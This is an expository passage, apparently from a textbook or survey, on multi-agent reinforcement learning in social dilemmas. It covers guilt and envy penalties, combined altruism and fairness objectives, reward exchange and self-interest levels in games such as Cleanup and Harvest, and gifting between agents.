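The fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest takes 1 unit of reward from its user and 50 from its target, so $c$ is 0.02. With $c$ that low, an envy weight of about 0.09 would be enough for the enforcer to fine a lone free rider 1.02 units. The fine would cut the free rider's reward from 3.4 to 2.38, which is less than the 3.0 it could have had by contributing. In equilibrium, the threat of the fine deters free riding, so nobody is fined. Learning agents don't foresee the fine, so they have to be fined before they learn that free riding lowers their reward.

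### Comparing rewards over time

Like social value orientation, guilt and envy in these games compare rewards smoothed over time. Hughes and colleagues introduced the smoothing in 2018. They gave each agent a reward trace, a running total in which older rewards fade. Agent $j$'s trace is

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a further setting that controls the fading. If $\gamma\lambda$ were 0.9, an apple would add 1 to the trace when the agent ate it and still count for 0.35 ten steps later. Each agent observes everyone's trace and learns from its own reward minus the two penalties:

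$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\alpha_i B_i^t-\beta_i A_i^t$$

Here $B_i^t$ is the average, over all the other agents, of how far the agent's trace is below theirs, counting zero for each agent it is not below. The term $A_i^t$ is the same average for how far its trace is above theirs.

The penalty applies at every step for as long as the gap lasts, so these weights are not on the same scale as those in the pot game. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9, an agent that eats one apple while the others eat nothing receives a guilt penalty for a lead of 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on. These penalties add up to $10\beta$, so a guilt weight of 0.05 would subtract half an apple's worth of reward. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5.

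The first tests of the penalties used small games where two agents sat in separate rooms and could affect each other only by pressing buttons. Guilt-averse agents often reduced inequality by giving away some of their own apples, which left the other agent with more to eat. Envious agents reduced it by pressing a button that destroyed the richer agent's remaining apples, although they gained none themselves.

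### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

In the larger games, guilt worked better in Cleanup and envy worked better in Harvest. When all five agents in Cleanup were guilt-averse, two of them steadily cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's collective return was high. Envy brought no similar improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped a little, but envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents was envious. That agent fined the others for over-picking, which kept the apples from running out.

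Each fine that hits an agent cancels the gain from eating 51 apples. Hughes and colleagues report that the Harvest groups lost huge amounts of reward to these fines, so their apple counts improved far more than their returns did.

Their explanation depends on what an agent can do about each penalty. In Cleanup, a guilt-averse agent that is ahead of the others can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because cleaning grows apples for them to eat, and it learns this quickly by trial and error. An envious agent can fine a free rider, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt is an unreliable guide to when to leave apples alone, because the reward gaps between agents shift whenever the layout of the apples changes. An envious agent can instead fine an offender when and where it over-picks.

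The effects of guilt and envy also depend on what agents learn first. Guilt has no effect until several agents cooperate, as in the pot game. Hughes and colleagues argue that the first behaviour agents learn in Cleanup includes some cleaning, so guilt can have an effect there. In Harvest they first learn to grab apples, which leaves little cooperation for guilt to reinforce but gives an envious agent plenty of targets.

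They also concede that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since guilt worked only when most of the group had it. In the pot game, for example, three players with a guilt weight of 0.9 and no envy keep contributing alongside two free riders and end with 1.8 each, while the free riders get 2.8. Adding envy would protect the three only if they could also fine other players. Otherwise, it would just make them stop contributing.

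### Delaying the penalty

Inequity aversion could help both by changing which behaviour earns the most reward and by giving the agent feedback sooner. An agent that strips a patch in Harvest gets its apples at once, while the loss from slower regrowth is spread over hundreds of later steps. This delay makes credit assignment, working out which earlier action caused a reward, hard. A penalty that arrives with the apples removes much of that difficulty.

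To test this, Hughes and colleagues delayed the same penalties. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and effective policing developed in Harvest only when envy coincided with the over-picking. Changing the agents' incentives is therefore not enough if the penalty comes at the wrong time. However, the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit comes from timing alone, because the delay also distorts the incentives. An agent that receives a late penalty may associate it with whatever it is doing then.

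### The cleaner that looks poor

A recent test compared inequity aversion directly with an altruistic bonus. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, used proximal policy optimization, a newer and now very common learning algorithm. They tuned each method's weights on separate runs, then trained eight fresh groups per method. These are their results for Cleanup with five agents that could see the whole map:

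| Agents learn from | Collective return | Return of the poorest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 |
| Own reward plus a bonus for others' average trace | 1,530 | 0 |
| Inequity aversion, as in 2018 | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion with a look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

With the bonus, agents produced the most apples but shared them most unequally, and the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. With the original inequity aversion, agents produced over a third fewer apples, but none of them ended up with nothing.

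Mohamed and colleagues attribute part of the lost output to the traces, which count only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just cleaned the river therefore counts as poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. Agents in the orchard then incur a guilt penalty for being ahead of it, and the quickest way to avoid the penalty is to stop eating. With a strong guilt weight, the agents harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs, so the tuning process selected a weak one.

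Their remedy adds a look-ahead to each agent's trace, an estimate of what that agent will earn from its current position. The agents in the last row also estimated one another's rewards instead of observing them, but this does not explain the gain, because adding the look-ahead doubled the return for agents using the same estimates. With the look-ahead, the two lowest earners did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

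The look-ahead depends on what agents can see. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent to the 15-by-15 window that Hughes and colleagues used, inequity aversion with the look-ahead collapsed, even for agents with access to everyone's true rewards. The agents judged one another's prospects from windows on different parts of the map and reacted to gaps that did not exist.

Inequity aversion did far worse in their version of Harvest, which had seven agents. Selfish agents averaged a collective return of 211, and agents with the altruistic bonus averaged 657, although one agent took about 560 of that. The inequity-averse groups averaged −1,935, and only fines can make the return negative. The runs varied so widely that the average means little, and the group size and learning algorithm differ from the 2018 experiment. Still, the policing that had preserved the apples in 2018 took away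 far more reward here than the apples provided.

In Cleanup, the original inequity aversion also did worse with seven agents, yielding 345 apples, compared with 820 for three agents and 964 for five. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they did not isolate the cause.

Because the traces restart with every episode, they don't capture unfairness that builds up over many episodes. In Escape Room, another game in the same study, three of five agents must pull a lever and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and collect 10 each. Inequity-averse agents learned to reach the best total, 17, but the same three pulled the lever every time. Adding a ledger that carried earnings over from one episode to the next spread the losses among the agents. The poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, but the total fell to about 13.

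Researchers usually set the guilt weight by trial and error, and a weight that suits one game may stop agents from eating in another. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead derived the weight from human data. Forty people had chosen between safe payoffs and lotteries for themselves and a partner, and rated their happiness during the task. The weight, 1.118, was based on how much unhappier they were after a partner's bad outcome when they had made the choice themselves. In a simulated version of the task, agents with that weight chose the safe option 46% of the time, compared with 48% for people and 10% for selfish agents. However, the weight's standard error is 7.39, far larger than the weight itself, and each condition had a single training run, so the close match with people could be luck.

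### Combining altruism and fairness

A guilt penalty can fall when everyone earns less, and an altruistic bonus can rise while one agent takes everything. Wei, Ogura and colleagues combine concern for others' rewards with concern for equality in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but has the layout of a 2022 conference paper, so its experiments are probably several years older than its date. For two agents, the utility is

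$$u=\left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho}+(1-\alpha)R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the agent's own return and $\rho$ controls fairness. At $\rho=1$ the formula is a plain weighted sum, and as $\rho$ falls, an unequal split scores lower. (The paper describes $\rho=0$ as ignoring inequality, but its formula does so at $\rho=1$.) Wei and colleagues apply the formula to returns, which are discounted future rewards, whereas the traces use past rewards. They handle gains and losses separately because the formula doesn't work for negative numbers.

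Their Cleanup agents used $\alpha=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$, so each put more than twice as much weight on its partner as on itself. Here is how such an agent would score three ways of dividing ten apples:

| Own apples | Partner's apples | Plain weighted sum ($\rho=1$) | With fairness ($\rho=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.02 |

Under the plain sum, the agent does best when its partner eats everything. The fairness term makes that much worse than an even split.

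Pairs of agents trained in Cleanup, with ten runs for each method. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning beam at least 50 times per episode.

| Agents learn from | Both clean, "Hard" setting (beam fails half the time) | Both clean, "Normal" setting | Collective return per step, "Hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Team reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
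| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

Under team reward, one agent did all the cleaning in every run while the other ate apples. The pair cleaned almost as much in total as the pair with the combined utility but earned 42% less. A likely reason is that one agent cannot pick apples as fast as two.

Wei and colleagues varied the strength of altruism and fairness separately in Cleanup. More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made the division of rewards and work very unequal. A stronger fairness term did not change the amount of cleaning but spread work and rewards more evenly.

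In Harvest, agents with the combined utility earned 0.72 per step, against 0.58 for team reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. All methods used the same single random seed, so this ranking is less reliable than the one in Cleanup. Rewards were already nearly equal among selfish agents, with an equality score of 0.99, so fairness could add little, and altruism accounted for most of the improvement.

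Pairs are also an easy test, just as the pot game is no dilemma for two players. Cleanup seems similar, since one agent cleaned in all ten selfish pairs. Wei and colleagues acknowledge three limits: others' rewards add noise when they are unrelated to the agent's own actions, the agents seldom punish free riders, and every agent had the same preferences. Their results also don't show how an agent with this utility would do against a selfish partner.

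Another 2026 proposal builds fairness into one objective for the whole group. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that penalties based on past rewards break the rules of a Markov game, since the same action in the same state can bring a different reward depending on what happened earlier. (Hughes and colleagues reduce this problem by letting agents observe the traces.) Xu and colleagues have all agents maximise the sum of

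$$\frac{(\nu+V_i)^{1-a}}{1-a}$$

over the agents, where $V_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return, $\nu$ is a positive constant and $a$ sets the strength of fairness. At $a=0$ this amounts to the plain total. At $a=1$, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and as $a$ grows the objective approaches the return of the poorest agent alone.

Unlike guilt, this objective can start cooperation. With $a=1$ and $\nu$ left out, its value in the pot game is 0 when nobody contributes. A single contribution raises it to $\ln 0.6+4\ln 1.6\approx 1.37$, and each further contribution raises it again. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their algorithm never lowers the objective from one update to the next. They also report higher total rewards and fairer outcomes than the unmodified algorithms in Cleanup and Harvest. The proof assumes positive rewards, which rules out fines. It also assumes that every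 agent adopts the shared objective, so it gives no protection against an agent that keeps its own objective.

### Agents with unequal abilities

All these comparisons treat a difference in reward as a sign that somebody is not cooperating, which is wrong when one agent earns more for the same behaviour. If one player in the pot game starts with 2 units instead of 1 and everyone contributes 1, that player ends with 4 and the others with 3. Each of the others then incurs an envy penalty, although nobody is free riding. One of them can close the gap by keeping its own unit, which leaves it and the richer player with 3.4 each. The guilt weight needed to prevent this is $(1.6+\alpha)/3$. With an envy weight of 1, that is 0.87, compared with 0.4 when all players start equal. The players would need the same guilt weight if the richer one were a free rider.

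Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, found the same problem in learning agents. They trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Their version has the older beam, which temporarily removes its target instead of fining it. Under inequity aversion, the envy penalty on the low earners was so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, the low earners aimed the beam at the high earners because this narrowed the reward gap.

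Their correction measures each agent against its own record. If $L_i$ and $H_i$ are the lowest and highest values that agent $i$'s trace has reached so far, the correction replaces the trace with

$$\frac{e_i^t-L_i}{H_i-L_i}$$

which runs from 0 at the agent's worst to 1 at its best. The paper illustrates the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets 5 extra years whatever happens. That prisoner's best outcome is 5 years and the other's worst is 3, so a raw comparison always puts the same one ahead. After rescaling, both score 0.67 when they cooperate and 0.33 when they both defect.

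Demir and colleagues made two other changes. Agents whose actions have larger effects get larger weights on guilt and envy, and agents use information from those they can see to learn how more distant agents are doing, without access to everyone's rewards. They report that with all three changes, both types of agent in Harvest harvested actively and the beam no longer fell mainly on high earners. In Coins, a two-agent game where taking a coin of the other agent's colour reduces that agent's reward, both learned to collect only their own colour. The corrected methods also did better when agents differed in abilities instead of rewards, for example when half of the Harvest agents had a wider beam. The main experiments introduce the three changes together, so they do not show how much each one contributes. The researchers also still set the agent-specific weights by hand.

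Rescaling also changes what fairness means. A low earner at its highest return so far counts as equal to a high earner at its own highest, even though the low earner gets a third as much per apple. Whether that is right depends on whether the designer wants equal effort or equal earnings. Mohamed and colleagues met a related problem when they made an apple worth 2 to two of five Cleanup agents and 1 to the rest. Under every method, those two ate about as many apples as the others, so their return was about twice as high.

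## How much reward must agents share before contributing pays?

An altruistic bonus or a guilt penalty changes what an agent learns from, but it moves no reward from one agent to another. Reward exchange does. Each agent keeps a share $s$ of its extrinsic reward, splits the rest equally among the others and receives part of theirs in return. With $n$ agents, agent $i$ ends up with

$$r'_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

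The agents settle on $s$ once, before play starts, and it then applies to everything they earn.

### The threshold in the pot game

A player who contributes lowers its own reward by 0.4 and raises each of its four co-players' rewards by 0.6. Under reward exchange it bears only a share $s$ of its loss. Each co-player passes on $1-s$ of its gain, and a quarter of that goes to the contributor. The contributor's final reward therefore changes by

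$$-0.4s+4\times\frac{1-s}{4}\times 0.6=0.6-s$$

| Share kept, $s$ | Contributor's part of its own loss | Contributor's part of the co-players' gains | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | +0.12 | −0.20 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.36 | +0.20 |
| 0.2 | −0.08 | +0.48 | +0.40 |

A player gains by contributing when $s$ is below 0.6, however many others contribute. A unit that it keeps is worth $s$ to it after the exchange. A unit that it contributes becomes 0.6 for every player, and is still worth 0.6 to it after the exchange because exchanging equal amounts changes nothing. With a multiplier of $m$ and $n$ players, the threshold is $m/n$, which falls to 0.3 for ten players when the multiplier is 3.

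The incentive is the same as under an altruistic bonus. Dividing the exchange formula by $s$ turns it into the agent's own reward plus $w=\frac{1-s}{(n-1)s}$ times the sum of the others' rewards, and $s=0.6$ gives $w=1/6$, the break-even weight for the bonus. The exchange differs from the bonus in how much each player ends up with. Suppose one player contributes and $s$ is 0.5. Before the exchange, it has 0.6 and each free rider has 1.6. Afterwards, it has 1.1 and they have about 1.48 each. The contributor still has less than each free rider, but more than the 1 unit it would have had if nobody contributed.

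This refund is real only if the agents actually hand over the reward. In the training experiments described below, the exchange changes only the signal that agents learn from.

At $s=1/n$, an agent weights its own reward and each co-player's reward equally, at $1/n$. Every agent then receives the group's average reward, which is the team reward. In the pot game this happens at $s=0.2$, where a contributor gains 0.4, a fifth of the 2 units its contribution adds to the total.

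### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use this threshold to measure how hard cooperation is in a game. They count a dilemma as resolved when cooperating is every agent's best choice whatever the others do. The symmetrical self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while equal exchange of the rest still resolves the dilemma. The lower this level, the more reward agents must share.

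The level cannot fall below $1/n$. Under their definition of a social dilemma, an agent that switches to cooperating always raises the group's total reward, so an agent with the team reward always gains by switching.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. The player bears a share $s$ of the loss and receives a share $1-s$ of the gain, so the two balance at $s=3/4$. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, the level is 2/3. Players must share rewards in Stag Hunt to make hunting worthwhile when a partner defects, and in Chicken to remove the temptation to defect when a partner cooperates.

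Players must share the same amount of reward whether they play the game once or for a known number of rounds. Nothing follows the last round, so it requires as much sharing as a single game. Choices in the second-to-last round cannot affect what happens in the last, so the same argument applies to that round, and so on back to the first.

### Sharing only with the agents who matter

Equal exchange can waste reward on agents whose choices make no difference to the giver. In a three-player game by Willis and colleagues, the players sit in a ring, and each either gains 1 by defecting or gives 3 to the next player by cooperating. For cooperating to earn as much as defecting under equal exchange, each player can keep at most 3/5 of its reward and must give 1/5 to each of the others. If each player instead shares only with the player before it, the only one who can help it, it can keep 3/4. A cooperator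 then gets back a quarter of the 3 it gives, which equals the 3/4 it would keep by defecting.

The general self-interest level, $g^*$, allows for such arrangements. Let $t_{ij}$ be the fraction of agent $i$'s reward that goes to agent $j$, so agent $i$ keeps $t_{ii}$. Each agent's fractions add up to 1. $g^*$ is the highest value that the smallest $t_{ii}$ can take in any arrangement that resolves the dilemma.

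Targeting does not reduce how much players must share in the pot game, because a contribution benefits all the co-players equally. To break even, a player needs 0.6 times the sum of the fractions it receives from others to be at least 0.4 times the fraction it keeps. Summed over all five players, this condition means they can keep at most 0.6 of their rewards on average, the same as with equal exchange. They can still make fewer transfers, with each player giving 0.4 of its reward to a single neighbour, as long as everyone also receives from one.

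Finding the smallest transfers is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The program maximises the smallest share any agent keeps, while ensuring that after the transfers each agent does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the others choose. This takes $n\,2^{n-1}$ conditions, one for each agent and each combination of the others' choices, or 80 for five agents and over a million for 17. On a laptop, the solver took 0.02 seconds for eight agents and 86 seconds for 17, with the time roughly tripling for each added agent. For an irregular three-player game, it found a general level of 0.487, compared with 0.364 for equal exchange.

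Willis and colleagues then asked how the difficulty changes as groups grow. They placed players on four kinds of graph, where each connected pair plays a two-player dilemma and a player makes the same choice towards everyone. With the Prisoner's Dilemma above, their formula for equal exchange gives $s^*=3/(n+2)$ on all four graphs, which is 0.43 for five players and 0.03 for a hundred. With targeted transfers, the graphs differ:

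| Graph | Who affects whom | Share kept, 5 players | Share kept, 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical | Each player affects one neighbour | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Circular | Everyone affects everyone, near neighbours most | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Symmetrical | Everyone affects everyone equally | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Tycoon | One player deals with all the others, who deal only with it | 0.43 | 0.03 |

How much reward players must share depends less on the number of players than on how widely the benefit of one player's cooperation spreads. On the circular graph, a player needs to share only with its two nearest neighbours, since players further away get enough from their own neighbours. On the symmetrical graph, each co-player receives a smaller part of the benefit as the group grows, so it has less to give back. The tycoon has to reward every other player out of one income, which limits how much any player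 can keep.

Neither kind of level covers games in which the best outcome needs agents to do different things. Willis and colleagues built a three-player example where the group does best if exactly two cooperate. Equal exchange with $s=3/5$ makes each of the three best outcomes stable, but each player would rather be the defector, and the exchange doesn't settle who that will be. If they agree on the defector beforehand, unequal transfers can make the chosen outcome every player's best option, but someone then keeps only 3/11 of its reward. A group deciding who cleans a river while the others pick apples may face a similar problem.

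### Comparison with the selfishness level

The selfishness level of Apt and Schäfer, which is 0.2 for the pot game, is a weight $\alpha$ on the group's total, not a share that agents keep. Adding $\alpha$ times the total to everyone's reward seems to create reward from nowhere, and Willis and colleagues object that the method leaves its source unexplained. But Apt and Schäfer also give a version that redistributes a fixed budget. They divide each altered reward by $1+\alpha n$, which brings the total back to what it was. The result is the same as reward exchange with

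$$s=\frac{1+\alpha}{1+\alpha n}$$

For the pot game this is 1.2/2, or 0.6. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, $s$ approaches $1/n$. So in a game with an infinite selfishness level, such as their tragedy of the commons, exchange can make the best outcome stable only if the agents share everything equally.

Adding players can make a game look easier on one scale but no different on the other. Apt and Schäfer analyse a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ and gives a benefit $b$ to every other player. The selfishness level is $\frac{c}{b(n-1)-c}$. With $b=3$ and $c=1$, it falls from 0.5 for two players to 0.09 for five, which suggests a milder dilemma, but the share that players can keep stays at 3/4. The weight $\alpha$ falls because it multiplies a total that grows with the group. In public goods games with a fixed multiplier, the problem gets harder on both scales as the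 group grows.

A larger difference is that Apt and Schäfer require only that at least one of the best outcomes for the group be a Nash equilibrium, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be each player's best choice whatever the others do. Stag Hunt has a selfishness level of 0 by Apt and Schäfer's definition because joint hunting is already an equilibrium, although selfish learners often end up foraging. Under Willis and colleagues' requirement, the players can keep at most 2/3 of their own rewards. This requirement is more useful for agents that learn by trial and error, because they can settle into a bad equilibrium.

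Apt and Schäfer considered a stricter measure that requires every equilibrium to be a best outcome, but decided against it. Suppose two players get 1 each if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this outcome remains an equilibrium however large $\alpha$ is. The stricter measure would therefore be infinite for this game, even though the players have no conflict.

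### Estimating the level by training agents

No payoff table exists for games like Cleanup and Harvest, so in 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated their self-interest levels by training. They used three games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments: Commons Harvest and Cleanup with seven agents each, and Externality Mushrooms with five. The procedure had three stages:

1. **Selfish training.** The researchers started with one agent and added others one at a time, with every agent learning only from its own reward.
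2. **A stepwise fall in $s$.** They introduced reward exchange and increased it in nine steps. An agent's own reward at first counted 20 times as much as a co-player's, and by the last step the two counted equally. Each step continued from the previous one and lasted 9,000 episodes.
3. **A statistical comparison.** They ran everything with five random seeds and found the $s$ with the highest mean collective reward. A one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with a single reference group, then showed which other values of $s$ did significantly worse, at a threshold of 0.1. The estimate is the largest $s$ that did not.

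Starting with selfish agents makes the test harder to pass. If agents that have already learned to act selfishly still learn to cooperate at some $s$, agents with other starting points probably will too.

These are the results near the threshold, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Share kept, $s$ | Weight of own reward relative to a co-player's | Commons Harvest: mean collective reward | p-value | Cleanup: mean collective reward | p-value |
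|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | – | – |
| 0.33 | 3 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | 0.00 |
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 540 (45) | highest | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | highest |
| 0.22 | 1.7 | 524 (30) | 0.27 | 4,289 (674) | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | 1.3 | – | – | 4,313 (504) | 0.17 |

The estimated level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. Both are therefore harder dilemmas than a seven-player pot game with a multiplier of 3, which has a level of 0.43. A level of 0.29 in that game would correspond to a multiplier of about 2.

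In Commons Harvest, the rise from 208 to 540 reflects both more groups recovering and groups doing better. At $s=0.46$ the standard deviation is larger than the mean, which suggests that some groups kept the apples alive while others still stripped the map. By $s=0.29$ all five groups had recovered. Even then, the seven agents together collected less than a single agent did alone on the map. With rewards shared equally, all seven would have earned more if six had stayed away from the apples and let the seventh pick them.

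The difference between the two games is not well established. In Cleanup, $s=0.29$ failed the test with a p-value of 0.06, but it would have passed at the more usual threshold of 0.05, and the two games would then have the same estimated range. Agents at lower values of $s$ had also trained for longer, because each step continued from the last, so extra practice may explain some of the improvement.

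Willis and colleagues addressed part of that concern in a second experiment. They took agents that had learned each game alone, put them into full groups and trained them at one fixed $s$. Groups with no exchange never learned to cooperate. Groups at the estimated level did best in both games, ahead of groups with the team reward. Groups whose agents kept slightly more of their own reward also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. The estimate is therefore the share at which selfish groups can learn to cooperate, and agents without selfish habits may be able to keep more.

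In recordings of Cleanup after selfish training, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples had run out. After training with exchange, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. At $s=0.25$, with six harvesters picking equal amounts, such a cleaner would still earn zero extrinsic reward, but after the exchange it would receive 12.5% of the group's total and each harvester would receive 14.6%.

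### When the problem is learning, not incentives

Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2 split among all five agents, and a blue one gives 3 split among everyone except the eater. Reward exchange slightly lowered the collective reward, even though red looks like the selfish choice.

Willis and colleagues traced this to the way mushrooms regrow. Eating one makes more of the same colour appear, so an agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later when others eat the new ones. Green is therefore the better choice even for a selfish agent. Agents that trained in a full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost nothing but red. Agents that trained while the group grew did learn it, because each agent gets more from a green mushroom when the group is smaller. A group trained on individual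 rewards can therefore do badly even without a conflict of interest, and a designer who saw only the low score might add reward sharing that the game does not need.

Guo and colleagues tested reward exchange more widely in SocialJax, though with only five settings. They describe each one by how much a co-player's reward counts relative to the agent's own, from 0 (own reward only) to 1 (team reward). These are the mean returns for six of their nine games:

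| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest, separate rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Coins, the measured results can be checked against the payoffs. An agent that takes a coin of the other's colour gains 1, and the other agent loses 2. When the agent gives the other's reward a relative weight of 0.5, the gain and loss cancel out, and leaving the coin for its owner becomes slightly better. The measured return plateaus at exactly that weight.

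In Cleanup, both studies got the best result when an agent's own reward counted twice as much as a co-player's. Agents earned nearly twice the return they did under the team reward, perhaps because agents that share all their reward find it harder to learn which of their own actions helped.

The studies seem to disagree about Harvest on an open map. Guo and colleagues conclude that it needs the full team reward, while Willis and colleagues found that a relative weight of 0.4 was enough. Much of the difference comes from how Guo and colleagues chose the weight. They took the smallest one with a return of at least 95% of the best, and 0.75 narrowly missed, with a return of 393 against a best of 420 (94%). That gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so 0.75 might well have qualified under a significance test. The apples also regrow more slowly in their version.

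In Gift Refinement, each token is worth 1 when cashed in, and when an agent gives one to another agent, the recipient gets three. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so giving should increase the giver's weighted reward at any relative weight above 1/3. Guo and colleagues suggest that the game needs full sharing because the incentive to free ride is particularly strong, but the low returns at 0.5 and 0.75 are probably partly due to the difficulty of learning to give.

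The mushroom game provides similar evidence. In Guo and colleagues' version, exchange raised the return from 232 to 415. Their rules differ somewhat from those of Willis and colleagues, but they describe no gradual introduction of players, so exchange may have been making up for the learning failure that Willis and colleagues found. An estimate of how much reward agents must share therefore depends on how well a particular algorithm learns as well as on what the game rewards.

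### Binding agreements and a common unit

The threshold assumes that agents cannot back out after the rewards arrive. A reinforcement learning designer can guarantee this by writing the reward sharing into the training signal. Independent parties would need enforcement, such as a legal contract or a program that makes the transfers automatically.

Agents would also need a reason to agree to share. Suppose four pot-game players agree to exchange rewards among themselves and the fifth stays out. The threshold within the group of four is still 0.6, so with $s$ below that they all contribute and end with 2.4 each. The outsider gets 3.4, but would get 3.0 if it joined. Agreeing to share is then itself a social dilemma, which contracts and markets in reward shares try to address. A player's beliefs can also remove its reason to join. In Chicken, a player that is sure its partner will cooperate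 expects to get 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to sign an agreement that would leave it with 3.

Rewards must also be in a unit that every agent values equally. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same number doesn't affect the self-interest level, but multiplying only one player's payoffs changes it. In an example from Willis and colleagues, tripling one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma lowers the general level from 3/4 to 1/2, although neither player's preferences have changed. Joint cooperation gives the two players 9 and 3 before the transfers and 6 each afterwards, and the player who started with 9 may not think that fair. They suggest handing the surplus to a neutral party, which returns it only to players who cooperated, leaving the two players in this example with 8 and 4.

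## What happens when agents can give each other reward?

With gifting, each agent gets an extra action that hands some reward to others, and it learns for itself when to use it. Unlike reward exchange, this doesn't require an agreement before play starts about how much everyone shares. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to study gifting with learning agents. They gave the agents no instructions about when to give, to see whether they would find a use for the action through ordinary reinforcement learning.

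### Three rules for who pays

Lupu and Precup tried three rules:

| Rule | What a gift costs the giver | Limit on giving | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | The full value of the gift | None | Unchanged |
| Fixed budget | Nothing | An allowance that resets every episode | Rises |
| Replenishable budget | Nothing | An allowance that starts at zero and grows with the agent's extrinsic reward | Rises |

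Agents cannot spend their gift budget on themselves. When the budget is replenishable, gifts received don't refill it, since two agents could otherwise keep refilling each other's budgets. Budgeted gifts add to the total reward, which can distract agents from the game.

Under all three rules, a gift is at most a reward for useful work. In Gift Refinements, from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), giving is itself useful because it multiplies the tokens. Two players can turn one token into nine with about ten gifts back and forth.

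### Buying a contribution in the pot game

If the co-players respond to a contribution with zero-sum gifts totaling more than 0.4, the contributor gains more from the gifts than it loses by contributing. The gifts have to depend on the contribution, because a player who would get them anyway does best to keep its unit.

Suppose each co-player gives 0.15. The contributor ends with 1.2 and each giver with 1.45, so all five have more than the 1 unit they would have had if nobody contributed. If instead only one co-player gives, and it gives 0.45, it ends with 1.15, the contributor with 1.05, and the other three with 1.6 each. The lone giver still gains, but would gain more if another co-player gave instead. This is second-order free riding, in which an agent benefits from incentives that others provide without helping to provide them.

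Even when every player cooperates, one player who stops giving reward can undo the cooperation. Suppose all five players contribute, and each gives 0.11 to each of the others for contributing. Everyone gives away 0.44, receives 0.44 and ends with 3. If one player stops giving, that player ends with 3.44 and the others with 2.89. Those four now receive only 0.33 for contributing, which lowers their payoff by 0.4 before gifts, so they do better to stop contributing.

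Giving is harder to learn because its effects are delayed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* that a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually several episodes later. A standard learner credits an action only with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so the gift counts only as a loss. When the researchers added a gift action to Escape Room, the game in which some agents must pull a lever so that another can leave, agents solved it in some runs, but results varied widely. Their method replaces the gift action with a learned incentive function.

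### How incentives collapse

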